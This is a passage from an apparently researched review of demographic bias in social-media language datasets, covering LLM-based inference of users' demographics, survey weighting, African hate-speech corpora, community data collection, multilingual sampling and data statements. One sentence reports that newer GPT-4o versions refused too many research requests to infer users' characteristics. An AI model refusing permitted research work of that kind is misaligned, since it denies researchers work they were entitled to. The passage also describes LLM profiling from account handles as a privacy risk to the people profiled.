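| Plus biography | 44 | 94 | 72 | 30 |
| Plus one tweet | 51 | 95 | 77 | 40 |
| Plus two more tweets | 52 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Plus profile picture | 58 | 98 | 85 | 49 |

Even with all the inputs, GPT-5 got all three attributes right for only half of the users. When GPT-5 and M3 were given the same inputs and three age groups, GPT-5 scored 66% for age and 98% for gender, while M3 scored 51% and 94%.

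Accuracy is probably lower on ordinary users, because Yang and colleagues chose people who had posted about their own birthdays and excluded anyone whose gender or race was unclear. Users did not report their own race. Annotators judged it, mainly from selfies, so the race figures measure agreement with how other people saw the users.

Names can be enough to infer race when no other attribute is needed. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified the race of 90.4% of 1,000 US local officials from their names and cities. About 65% of the 1,000 officials were White, and White names are easier to classify. The model may also have recognised some officials, whose race often appears in news reports and on campaign sites.

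How well users can be labeled also depends on the platform. *Polarization by Default* (2026) used two small language models to label X users and kept a label only when both agreed, which they did 79% of the time. It did not label Reddit or Bluesky users because it could not collect equivalent biographies there, and without biographies the models could determine minority status for only about 30% of users. This is a serious obstacle to weighting Reddit posts by race.

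### How wrong guesses distort the weights

Studies in Golder's review reported accuracies from 45% to 93% in identifying users' race or ethnicity, with significantly worse results for people of colour. One program that used names recognised 94% of White users but only 33% of Black users. In another study, people labelling profiles by hand correctly identified 90% of Black and White users but only 45% to 60% of Hispanic and Asian users. A third of the studies in the review did not measure their accuracy.

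Labelling errors can weaken a correction even when they barely change the group totals. In the earlier example, if software misclassifies a quarter of the 200 older users as younger and 5% of the 800 younger users as older, it labels 810 users as younger, close to the true 800. But each labelled group now includes people from the other, so their vocabularies look more alike. The weighted estimate is 22.2% instead of 21%, which means about a quarter of the correction is lost.

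Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* that inferring demographics from posts can also be circular. They instead used posts from 1,000 X users whose demographics came from a survey. News and social issues were the subject of 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over, but 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. Software that learned to treat news as a sign of age would label some young people as old because they discuss it, and so exaggerate this difference.

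Ardehaly and Culotta (2017), in *Mining the Demographics of Political Sentiment from Twitter*, trained a model without labelling individuals, using groups of users and each group's known proportions from the census or polls. If a group is 30% Hispanic, training adjusts the model until its predictions for that group average 30%. This reduced error by 28% to 44% compared with simpler methods. But if the proportions describe all residents of a place, and its Twitter users differ from them, the training target is wrong. Golder makes the same criticism of other methods based on census data.

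### Predicting the health of counties

Researchers can rarely check whether weighting brought an estimate closer to the truth, because they usually turn to social media when they have no better measurement. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) makes this check possible by using tweets to predict four quantities for which official or survey figures exist in US counties: deaths from heart disease, deaths from suicide, average life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health.

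Giorgi and colleagues used data from 6.06 million users in 2,041 counties, with at least 100 users per county. Software estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from the language of their tweets. The researchers weighted users to match their county's census figures, then calculated each county's average word use. They converted these averages into 2,000 topics and trained a model to predict health from the topics. They tested the model only on counties not used to train it.

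The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values. The last row shows the best version of their improved method for each task.

| Weighted by | Heart disease | Suicide | Life satisfaction | Poor or fair health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.445 | 0.748 | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.622 | 0.492 | 0.239 | 0.595 | 0.487 |
| Gender | 0.755 | 0.619 | 0.437 | 0.744 | 0.641 |
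| Income | 0.703 | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.716 | 0.599 |
| Education | 0.762 | 0.617 | 0.457 | 0.754 | 0.648 |
| Improved method | 0.769 | 0.626 | 0.542 | 0.778 | 0.679 |

Standard weighting by age made every prediction much worse, and weighting by income worsened three of the four. Weighting by education helped slightly. Combining attributes did not solve the problem, and raking on all four attributes lowered the average to 0.541.

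Giorgi and colleagues blame two problems. The first is that software that guesses age or income tends to pull its guesses towards the average of the people it learned from. The median inferred age in a typical county was 22, while national surveys suggested about 29 for Twitter users. The software therefore identified too few older people, and those few received extreme weights. The second problem is that a county with 100 users may have almost nobody in some of the 11 age bands. If only one of those users appears to be over 65, but 15% of residents are, that user gets a weight of 15, and their favourite words can dominate the county's average.

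The improved method has three parts:

- Estimator redistribution stretches the inferred values until their national distribution matches Pew Research Center's figures for Twitter users.
- Adaptive binning merges neighbouring bands until each contains a minimum number of users, usually 50.
- Informed smoothing adds a few imaginary users who match the county's census mix. With 10 of them, the older user's group has a share of (1 + 1.5) ÷ 110, or 2.3%, and the weight falls from 15 to 6.6.

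Redistribution alone raised the average correlation for age weighting from 0.487 to 0.587, which was still below the result with no weighting. The improvement over the unweighted model came from the other two parts. Weighting by income and education, with the same settings for every task, gave an average of 0.676.

Giorgi and colleagues report that the share of variation explained rose by 17.8% on average. Most of that increase comes from life satisfaction, where the share rose by 53%, from 0.187 to 0.286. The increase was under 5% for heart disease and suicide and about 9% for poor or fair health. The researchers chose the settings that scored best on the same counties they used to report the results, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

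Standard weighting may also have done badly because prediction differs from estimating an average. If Twitter users are skewed in much the same way in every county, a model can learn how their tweets relate to the county's actual health, and weights mostly add noise. The initial income weights were similar across counties. The failure of age weighting here is therefore not evidence that it would fail when estimating how many people use a word.

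Weighting seems to work better where data are plentiful. Giorgi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Culotta weighted users in the 100 most populous counties by inferred gender and race. This improved predictions for 20 of 27 health measures.

They did not weight by race. They also kept only English tweets using *langid.py*, which Blodgett and colleagues found rejects African American English (AAE) more often than other English. None of their weights could correct for that loss directly.

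### An election poll without questions

In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) polled X users without asking them questions. GPT-4o used their profiles and posts to estimate their demographics and how they would vote. Cerina selected users to fill demographic quotas, then applied multilevel regression and post-stratification. This method estimates each small group's views partly from similar groups, which makes the estimates more stable when a group has few members, and then weights the groups by their population shares.

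The final poll before the 2024 US presidential election drew on 1,054 users and predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC). Only six states changed hands, so repeating the 2020 results would have got 45 right. The model's instructions also included the 2020 result in each user's state. The poll combined inference, quotas, regression and weighting, so it does not show how much the weighting contributed.

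### Resampling with inferred gender

Researchers can also resample data to try to make a model's predictions depend less on a demographic attribute. Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, tested whether this works when researchers have to guess the attribute. They used two groups of Twitter users who had answered surveys and agreed to link their accounts. One model predicted whether 541 people owned guns, and the other whether 473 people were willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine.

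Wang and Singh measured fairness by calculating the rate of positive predictions for each gender and dividing the lower rate by the higher. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and by a common rule anything above 0.8 is acceptable. They then removed some training examples at random from over-represented combinations of gender and outcome, and duplicated examples in under-represented ones.

Using self-reported gender raised the ratio for gun ownership from 0.65 to 0.89 and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The best inference program predicted gender correctly for about 80% of users. Using inferred gender still raised the ratio by about 0.18 for gun ownership and 0.10 for vaccination, again with little loss of accuracy. For gun ownership, inferred gender therefore produced much of the improvement seen with self-reported gender, but the vaccination ratio remained just below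 0.8.

The small samples make the size of these gains uncertain. In the gun ownership data, copying or removing about seven people in each of the four combinations would make gender and ownership independent. A higher ratio also does not always mean a more accurate model. In this sample, 32% of men and 27% of women owned guns, so a perfect model would score 0.84, lower than the resampled model's score. The ratio measures disparity in outcomes, so a model could score well on it and still make more mistakes about women than about men.

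Wang and Singh chose gender because software can infer it fairly accurately. They cite Ghosh and colleagues, who advise against using inferred demographics to make rankings fairer unless the inference is very accurate. Their result is therefore weak support for doing the same with race.

### People whom no weight can add

If a sample has no members of a group, the group's weight can't be calculated because the formula divides by its share of the sample. Researchers can merge the group with another, as adaptive binning does, or estimate its views from similar groups, as multilevel regression does. Both methods assume that the missing people resemble others in the sample, and neither can supply a dialect word that only the missing people use.

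The coverage formula still applies within each age group, so weighting can increase the error if older people on the platform differ from older people in general. Suppose that 25% of all older people use the word in the first example, but only 10% of those on the platform do, and that younger users are typical of their age group. The true figure is 0.55 × 30% + 0.45 × 25%, or 27.75%. The unweighted estimate of 26% is off by less than 2 points, while the weighted estimate of 21% is off by almost 7, even though the weighted sample matches the census on age.

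### Privacy and the need for labels

Demographic inference can harm the people it describes. A wrong guess assigns someone an identity they do not hold, and M3 and most other programs allow only two genders. Even a correct guess can expose something a person chose not to disclose. Golder reports that Twitter's rules prohibited inferring an individual's race or ethnicity and let academic researchers analyse such information only in aggregate.

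Language models have made this kind of profiling easy. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models with web access only the handles of 1,384 survey participants. The models looked up the accounts and guessed age, gender, class and politics, mostly with more than 50% accuracy. In a smaller test with accounts made for the study, the models gave answers even for suspended accounts, where only a name and picture were visible. Alizadeh and colleagues warn that political influence campaigns could use such profiling to target people, and recommend restricting it to approved research. Some safeguards exist, since Cerina kept using an older version of GPT-4o because newer versions refused too many requests to infer users' characteristics.

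The case for inferring users' demographics is that researchers cannot measure bias against a group without some way of telling who belongs to it. Wang and Singh point out that a model can treat men and women differently even without being given their gender, because word choice and other features serve as substitutes. Deleting the gender labels would hide this difference without removing it.

Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing only group-level data. Giorgi and colleagues released average word use by county and kept their guesses about individuals private. Golder recommends asking people directly where possible, for instance by requesting Twitter handles in an ordinary survey. This gives better labels but far fewer people. In the survey behind Wang and Singh's vaccine data, 689 of the 9,544 respondents agreed to link their accounts. Those who agree may also differ from other users,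 so the sample may still need weighting.

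## Collecting new text from under-represented groups

Weighting can make 200 older users count as 450, but it cannot add a word that none of the 200 wrote, so researchers also need to collect new text. Some set quotas for each country, and others recruit native speakers to find and label posts. A few ask people to donate their own writing or recordings, and sometimes the community itself runs the collection.

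### Quotas by country

The cheapest design uses text that is already public and controls how much comes from each place. *Mapping Languages* (2020), by the linguist Jonathan Dunn, describes a corpus of 423 billion words from Common Crawl, covering 148 languages and 158 countries. Dunn and Benjamin Adams then built balanced corpora for 50 language varieties, in which each country's share of the text matches its share of the language's speakers. Indian English, for example, makes up a far larger share of the balanced English text than of English text on the web.

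Quotas based on each country's share of speakers limit the size of a corpus. If a country has 20% of a language's speakers but only 10 million words online, a balanced corpus can't exceed 50 million words (10 million ÷ 0.20), even if other countries could supply a billion. Anyone who wants a larger corpus must relax the quota or repeat the scarce text.

Dunn also collects tweets by searching around cities. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021) points out that this avoids the bias of choosing posts by keyword or hashtag. But this method will find few rural writers. Dunn's language identifier is also reliable only for samples of at least 50 characters. Few English tweets of five words or fewer are that long, so dropping short tweets would lose much of the African American English (AAE) that Blodgett and O'Connor studied.

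*Representations of Language Varieties Are Reliable Given Corpus Similarity Measures* (2021) tests whether such corpora capture local usage by comparing web pages with tweets for 84 varieties of nine languages. The two sources agreed consistently, which suggests that both reflect how people in each country write. But they would also agree if the same sort of people, perhaps urban and well educated, wrote most of both. A national quota does not correct for age or class. Similarly, Pavalanathan and Eisenstein's county quotas barely changed the average age of their Twitter sample.

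### Posts that native speakers find and label

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, 75 of them with at least a million speakers each, but little research on language technology covers them. *AfriSenti* (2023) introduced a collection of more than 110,000 tweets in 14 languages, which native speakers labelled as positive, negative or neutral. Three people labelled each tweet, according to *HausaNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023), an entry in a competition that used the data. *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023) reports that the languages come from four of Africa's five regions and include the three with the most speakers: Swahili, Amharic and Hausa.

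Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) followed it with *AfriHate*, about 90,000 tweets in 15 languages, which native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. The tweets date from 2012 to 2023, and the team downloaded them before Twitter ended free academic access. Of these languages, Twitter could filter searches by language only for Amharic and Tigrinya. For most of the others, the team searched by keyword, hashtag, account and location. They asked native speakers for keywords, and influencers invited their followers to send in insults through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers picked out every tweet by hand.

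In some languages, searching for insults from even a good list returned mostly harmless tweets. For example, "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For eight languages, annotators therefore first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, and several people then labelled those.

This made the data more useful for training a detector but less representative of the language. In the Twi set, 84% of the tweets are abusive and fewer than 5% are neutral, which can't be how Twi speakers normally write. Muhammad and colleagues say that the datasets do not represent the full use of any of the languages. *AfriHate* reduces the shortage of labelled text in these languages, but a linguist couldn't use it to estimate how common a word is.

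Crowdsourcing sites had no suitable workers, so the team trained between 3 and 11 native speakers per language and paid them more than the minimum wage. They measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3)

Two annotators choosing at random among three labels would agree 1/3 of the time. Kappa ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. If the team used the form of kappa that assumes this rate of chance agreement, two annotators agreed on about 64% of tweets at the low end and 87% at the high end. Muhammad and colleagues attribute some of the high scores to how the tweets were selected before annotation.

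### Gains from the new labels

Muhammad and colleagues trained a separate copy of AfroXLMR-76L, a model already adapted to African languages, on each language's tweets, and another copy on the tweets from all 15 languages. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for the four languages with the most tweets and the four with the fewest.

| Language | Tweets | Trained on that language | Trained on all 15 |
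|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 21,092 | 91.7 | 91.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 10,599 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Hausa | 6,644 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| Tigrinya | 5,072 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| Zulu | 4,308 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| Twi | 3,901 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Xhosa | 3,683 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Algerian Arabic | 1,250 | 53.5 | 63.3 |

The languages with the least data gained most from sharing a model, while Swahili and Hausa lost about half a point each. Across all 15 languages the average gain was 1.6 points, two-fifths of which came from Algerian Arabic.

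A few labelled tweets also helped GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. It averaged 62.7 when Muhammad and colleagues gave it only definitions of the three labels, and 71.7 when they added 20 examples. In a separate comparison, the model trained on all 15 languages beat GPT-4o in 12 of them. One exception was Yorùbá, which has only 150 hateful tweets in the data. The trained model scored 11.8 at recognising hate in Yorùbá, compared with 53.0 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may need fewer examples.

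The team tested these models on tweets they had collected the same way as the training tweets. The scores would probably be much lower on an ordinary day's posts, as they were for the detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested. But nobody could have measured performance in most of these languages without the labels, and other researchers now use them to do so. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), for instance, tests models adapted to African social-media text on *AfriHate* and on emotion labels in 17 African languages.

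### Donated text

Some dialects appear mostly in private writing, which datasets of public posts omit. In 2014 the research project *What's up, Switzerland?* asked the public to send in WhatsApp conversations and received 617. Many were in Swiss German, a group of dialects that people often use in messages to friends but seldom in official documents.

European data-protection law makes data donation easier, because it entitles people to a copy of the data a platform holds about them. Donors request the file, and software on their own computers can extract the relevant parts and show them to the donors before anything reaches the researchers. Donors can also give their age and race in a questionnaire, so researchers don't have to guess. The file may include records of what donors read, so it can cover people who never post.

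The main weakness is that few people are likely to agree, as with the survey respondents in Wang and Singh's data. Donated conversations also contain messages from other people, who may not have agreed to share them.

### Te Hiku Media

Participation can be much higher when the request comes from within the community. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its archive of Māori-language recordings. In 2018 it held a competition in which groups recorded themselves reading sentences. In ten days about 2,500 people contributed some 310 hours of speech, Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. The resulting software transcribed Māori with 86% accuracy.

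The recordings are of people reading from a script, so they contain little of the variety of everyday posts. But the project shows that a language community can quickly gather a useful amount of data and still control it. Te Hiku turned down a company's offer to buy the recordings, and its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, allows others to use the data only for purposes that benefit Māori. This reflects the principle that a people has the right to govern data about itself, which Māori and other Indigenous groups call data sovereignty.

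OpenAI instead took audio from the web for Whisper, its speech-recognition model. The paper introducing Whisper lists 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected in 2023 that they did not know where these recordings came from or who had the right to share them. Some of the audio may also be mislabelled, since the paper reports that much of the audio labelled as Welsh was actually English.

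### Balancing languages in training

Even after a successful collection, the new text is tiny next to the English text available. Developers of multilingual models therefore often sample small languages more heavily. If language i has n_i units of text, they choose its share of the training text as

share of i = n_i^α ÷ (the sum of n^α over all languages)

where the power α is between 0 and 1. At 1, each language keeps its natural share, and at 0 all languages get equal shares. XLM-R, the multilingual model from which the AfroXLMR models descend, used 0.3.

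Suppose three languages have 1,000, 10 and 1 units of text. Raising these amounts to the power of 0.3 gives 7.94, 2.00 and 1, which add up to 10.94. The last column of the table is for a developer who trains on 1,011 units in total, the size of the whole collection.

| Units of text | Natural share (%) | Share at 0.3 (%) | Times the model sees each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.9 | 73 | 0.7 |
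| 10 | 1.0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 92 |

The smallest language's share rises from 0.1% to 9% only because the model is trained on the same text 92 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text. After that, the benefit of each further pass shrinks towards zero, so most of the 92 passes would waste computing power.

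Repetition also threatens privacy, because models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word the more often it appears in their training data. The risk would fall mainly on speakers of small languages, because the developer repeats their text most and their neighbours may easily recognise them.

*UniMax*, a method Google researchers published in 2023, limits the number of passes over each language's text. It divides the training text equally among the languages, up to that limit, and gives the remainder to the larger languages. With a limit of four passes, the three languages would get 95.6%, 4.0% and 0.4%. The smallest language would have four times its natural share instead of 92 times, and could gain more only if someone collected more text.

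Doubling the smallest language's text would double its share under that limit. Under the 0.3 rule, its share would rise only from 9% to 11%, but the number of passes over its text would fall from 92 to about 56. New text therefore helps under either rule, but neither rule helps a dialect within a language, because the formula treats all English as one language.

### The Gates Foundation's coalition

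On September 21, 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a much larger effort in *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*. The 60 signatories committed to a shared goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI models to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, Senegal's digital ministry, and African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat.

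They plan to build openly licensed datasets, measure progress, turn the data into tools and protect people's privacy and consent. Google had already begun funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly acknowledged that the company's products lag in many African languages.

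The announcement gave no joint budget and did not say how much the other signatories will contribute. A week earlier, the foundation had pledged $1 billion over two years for AI projects, including about $100 million to help build language datasets, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*. The amount for language data may be smaller, because allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) describes the same tenth of the money as paying for a "digital foundation" that includes such datasets. Even the full $100 million would be about 3 cents for each of the 3.4 billion people.

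The coalition will work out its structure and governance over the coming year, and a secretariat will track each member's promises. The announcement does not list the languages or define how well a tool must work in a language before its speakers count as able to use the tool. A low standard would make the target easy to meet, since current models can already produce some sort of answer in many languages. The announcement also does not specify whether a tool that works in a national standard language would count for speakers of its dialects. CODI, a member coalition that campaigns for a multilingual internet, has called on the technology companies to test their systems on low-resource languages.

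X, Reddit and Meta are not listed as signatories, so the agreement does not by itself open their posts to researchers. Te Hiku Media is not listed either. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the text of the commitment, promises both to make non-proprietary data "open to every builder" and to protect data sovereignty. These aims can conflict, since Te Hiku's licence is meant to stop some builders from using its data, and the commitment does not explain which aim would prevail.

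### Dialect text written by language models

A language model can write a million sentences in a dialect for far less than people would charge. But in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), Zaghouani argues that the same tools that speed up work on a dialect can also erase what is distinctive about it. Models are trained on much more of the standard language than of the dialect, so they tend to default to the standard form. For example, a model may replace *besh*, the future tense marker in Tunisian Arabic, with *sawfa* from Modern Standard Arabic. Models may also treat varied spelling as error, although in many dialects the spelling reflects pronunciation.

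One such substitution does little harm, but the effect accumulates if developers train later models on the output. Suppose a dialect word appears 10% less often in each model's output than in its training text. After five rounds, the word is 41% less common than in the original writing (1 − 0.9^5).

Rare words can disappear by chance even if a model has no preference for the standard variety. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words of a dialect and a model reproduces this rate exactly, the probability that the word never appears in 10,000 words of the model's output is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A new model trained only on that output could not learn the word. Many words that distinguish a dialect are rare, so they would be the first to disappear.

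Zaghouani proposes 12 guidelines for using models safely. Text written by people should remain the main source, and native speakers should review anything a model helped to produce. Dataset builders should label synthetic text, store it separately and perhaps limit it to 20% of a large dataset. They should also keep the original spellings, count typical dialect words in each new release and investigate any decline.

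The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how fast models drift towards the standard or whether the guidelines prevent that drift. Lin and colleagues' comparison of rule-made and human-written AAE supports the paper's caution, because the rule-made version was easier for models. A developer who tested a model only on rule-made dialect could therefore overestimate how well the model serves real speakers.

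Synthetic text is safer as a model's input than as the text it learns to produce. Developers of translation software have long used a method called back-translation. They take real sentences in a small language, have a program translate them into English, then train a new model to turn the English back into the originals. Only the English input is machine-written, so the model still learns to write the small language from sentences that people wrote. This follows the principle of putting real data first, but it requires some real text to start with.

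### Consent and the risks of inclusion

Most of the people whose text is in these collections never agreed to its use. Muhammad and colleagues removed usernames and paid their annotators, but they did not need permission from the people who wrote the tweets. In the Associated Press report that ABC News republished, E.M. Lewis-Jong, who heads Mozilla Data Collective, called training AI tools on language data scraped from the internet the "original sin". Mozilla Data Collective's platform instead lets communities upload datasets on their own terms.

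The objection is partly that a company could build a product from a community's language and sell it back to the speakers without paying them for the text they supplied. The coalition's commitment mentions local ownership and value that "flows back" to communities, but sets no rate or rule for payment.

Better language software can also make it easier to monitor the people who speak the language. About three-quarters of the hateful tweets in *AfriHate*'s Tigrinya set target politics, and the collection period includes the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Software trained on such data could help moderators find incitement. A government could use the same software to search for its critics, and the software's mistakes would also lead it to people who had written nothing hateful. Muhammad and colleagues warn that malicious users could misuse the data. They advise against removing posts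 automatically and want native or near-native speakers to check a model's decisions, but nothing in a downloaded dataset makes users follow this advice.

Zaghouani recommends restricting access to sensitive material, removing precise locations and sharing benefits with the people who contributed. Restricting access makes a dataset harder for outside researchers to check, because they cannot download it, and someone must decide who gets access. Te Hiku has roots in a particular community and can plausibly speak for many of its members, but no organisation represents all of the millions of people who speak AAE. Zaghouani acknowledges that finding representatives of a dispersed group may be difficult.

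Software can still affect communities that are left out of its training data. Platforms moderate posts in African languages whether or not their tools work well in those languages. Muhammad and colleagues describe places in the Global South where moderation was absent, and others where platforms censored posts for containing a keyword, regardless of context. A keyword filter that treats "aboki" as an insult would remove posts in which northern Nigerians use the word to address their friends. In medicine, mistakes could be dangerous. The foundation warned in its annual report that a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her waters had broken as "thrown away water".

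The case for a right to refuse is therefore strongest where a community can build or choose its own tools, as Te Hiku did. It is weaker where others will impose a system on people anyway, and refusal would make that system work worse for them. Even then, the harm of exclusion justifies asking for text and offering something in return, but not taking it without permission.

### What speakers say

Few studies have asked members of these groups what they want. Thompson, Al Haque and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Experiences Engaging the Margins in Data-Centric Innovation*, surveyed 261 technologists and researchers, of whom 249 identified as people of colour. On a scale from 1 (extremely easy) to 5 (extremely difficult), people of colour rated the difficulty of finding trustworthy data sources at 3.1 on average, and the other respondents rated it at 2.0. The comparison group had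 at most 12 people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The survey asked about finding other people's data, so it does not show whether respondents would give their own.

In *"I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive,"* Mengesha and colleagues (2021) asked African Americans to keep diaries about using speech recognition. When the software misheard them, participants felt that its makers had not designed it for people like them, and they changed how they spoke to make it work. Such diaries show how exclusion affects people, but these participants were not faced with a choice between better software and control of their recordings.

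In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 327 speakers of dialects and regional languages related to German. Respondents were most in favour of tools that understand dialect, such as voice assistants, and less keen on tools that produce it, such as translation into dialect or spellcheckers. A developer could respect that preference by collecting enough real speech and text for a model to understand a dialect, and having the model reply in standard German. People who don't speak a standard language that language technology already supports well might choose differently, because they also need the answer in their own language.

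## Reporting whose language a dataset contains

People who download a dataset can rarely tell from the text alone who wrote it. The dataset's builders usually know more, such as what they searched for and what they discarded, and can save later users from mistakes by writing this down.

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, cite surveys of papers from two conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, which found that 33% to 81% did not name the language they studied. The unnamed language always appeared to be English.

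### Data statements and datasheets

Bender and Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement, a structured description of whose language it contains and how the builders gathered it. Their original version has nine fields. The builder explains which texts are in the dataset and why, then identifies the language variety with a standard tag such as en-US and a description in words. The builder also reports the number of writers, their age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and social class, and any disordered speech. A similar field describes the annotators, because their backgrounds affect how they interpret the text they label. The remaining fields cover the situation (when, where and for whom people wrote), the genre and topic, recording quality, any source datasets, and other relevant information. Papers that reuse the dataset should include a summary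 of 60 to 100 words.

One of their examples describes about 19,000 tweets that an earlier team had labelled for hate speech. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*, and the racist tweets were mostly about Islam. A developer who wanted to detect antisemitic posts would therefore have good reason to use a different dataset.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a datasheet, a set of questions for the builders of any kind of dataset, including images, to answer. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The questions range from a dataset's motivation through its collection and cleaning to its maintenance. Several concern coverage. Builders explain what larger set they sampled from, whether the sample represents it and how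 they checked. If the dataset identifies groups by age or gender, they give each group's share and explain how they identified the groups. They also state whether the people in the data consented and could later withdraw.

Datasheets cover sampling and consent in more detail than data statements do, but language and annotators in less. No datasheet question on composition or collection requires a dataset's builder to name a language or dialect, so a builder could answer all of them without mentioning African American English (AAE). *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) extends the format to speech, paying attention to groups with different languages, accents and dialects.

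*Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes an online workshop in May 2020 at which 38 practitioners from 16 countries worked on data statements for 29 datasets. Some used the recording-quality field to report unreliable platform interfaces and linked posts that had disappeared, so the second version of the data statement format widened that field. It also added fields for preprocessing, limitations and ethical review, and borrowed details from datasheets.

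The current version of the data statement has 17 fields, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) explain one by one in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They advise dataset builders to consult communities about suitable demographic categories and to state explicitly when information is missing. They also discourage vague entries such as "all ages" or "all races".

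### An invented example

The table gives a short data statement for an invented corpus of geotagged English tweets. For each entry, the last column gives a claim that may be true but that this corpus cannot support, given that entry.

| Field | Entry | Claim ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Tweets with GPS coordinates from the ten largest US metropolitan areas, collected to compare city slang | "Few Americans use this word" |
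| Language variety | Tweets that Twitter labelled English; dialects not identified | "AAE is rare on Twitter" |
| Writers | 29,600 accounts; age, gender, race and first language unknown | "Women use this word more than men" |
| Annotators | Three White students aged 20 to 22 labelled 5,000 tweets as rude or polite | "These tweets would offend their intended readers" |
| Situation | Public, unedited posts from March to May 2018 | "Teenagers now say this to their friends" |
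| Preprocessing | No automated accounts or posts shared from other apps; at least ten tweets per account | "The average user sent 36 tweets" |

The corpus averages 36 tweets per account only because its builders removed less active users. It can still support a narrower claim, such as "In English tweets sent with coordinates by fairly active accounts in spring 2018, 'y'all' was more common in Houston than in Boston."

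### When nobody knows who the writers are

Published data statements for social media often leave the writers' details blank. *DaN+* (2021), a Danish dataset drawn partly from Twitter and Reddit, lists the writers' gender, age, race and class as unknown. *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) gives national varieties for seven of its eight languages but not for Hindi, because the Hindi text came from Twitter. It does report the gender, age range, native languages and social class of its 12 annotators. Researchers can easily question the people they hire, so a statement may describe a few annotators in detail but include almost nothing about thousands of writers.

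Some teams guess who wrote their data and say that they are guessing. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of aggressive comments in several languages, calls it a safe assumption that many of the writers were Indian or Bangladeshi, but adds that no data support this. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) uses Reddit posts from users whom moderators or others had verified as African American, and tweets whose writers are only likely to be speakers of African American English.

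Dataset builders can report their own choices even when they know nothing about the writers. They can give the exact query, the dates of posting and collection, the version of each filter, and how much each step removed. The next table lists these details for the invented corpus.

| Step | Tweets left | Users left | Tweets removed (%) | Users removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | – | – |
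| Remove automated accounts and posts from other apps | 1,400,000 | 80,000 | 30 | 20 |
| Keep tweets labelled English | 1,190,000 | 74,000 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Keep users with at least ten tweets | 1,071,000 | 29,600 | 10 | 60 |

Overall, 54% of the tweets remain but only 30% of the users, mainly because of the ten-tweet minimum.

The builders can also break down the 210,000 tweets that the language filter removed. Suppose that 120,000 had a Spanish label, 50,000 had labels for other languages and 40,000 had no label. If the builders read a random 200 of the unlabelled tweets and find that 150 are in English, the filter removed about 30,000 English tweets, roughly 2.5% of the English text in the search results. Readers can then see that the dataset may have lost some AAE, which such filters reject more often than other English, and that it lacks what bilingual people wrote in Spanish.

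To describe the people who wrote the text, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend citing a survey of a relevant larger population over guessing their demographics with software, which makes more mistakes about some groups than others. A survey of Twitter users would give useful context for this corpus, but it would describe everyone on the platform, and people who share their coordinates are younger than other users. The builders should therefore present the survey's figures as a description of Twitter users, not of the corpus.

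### How often builders document writers

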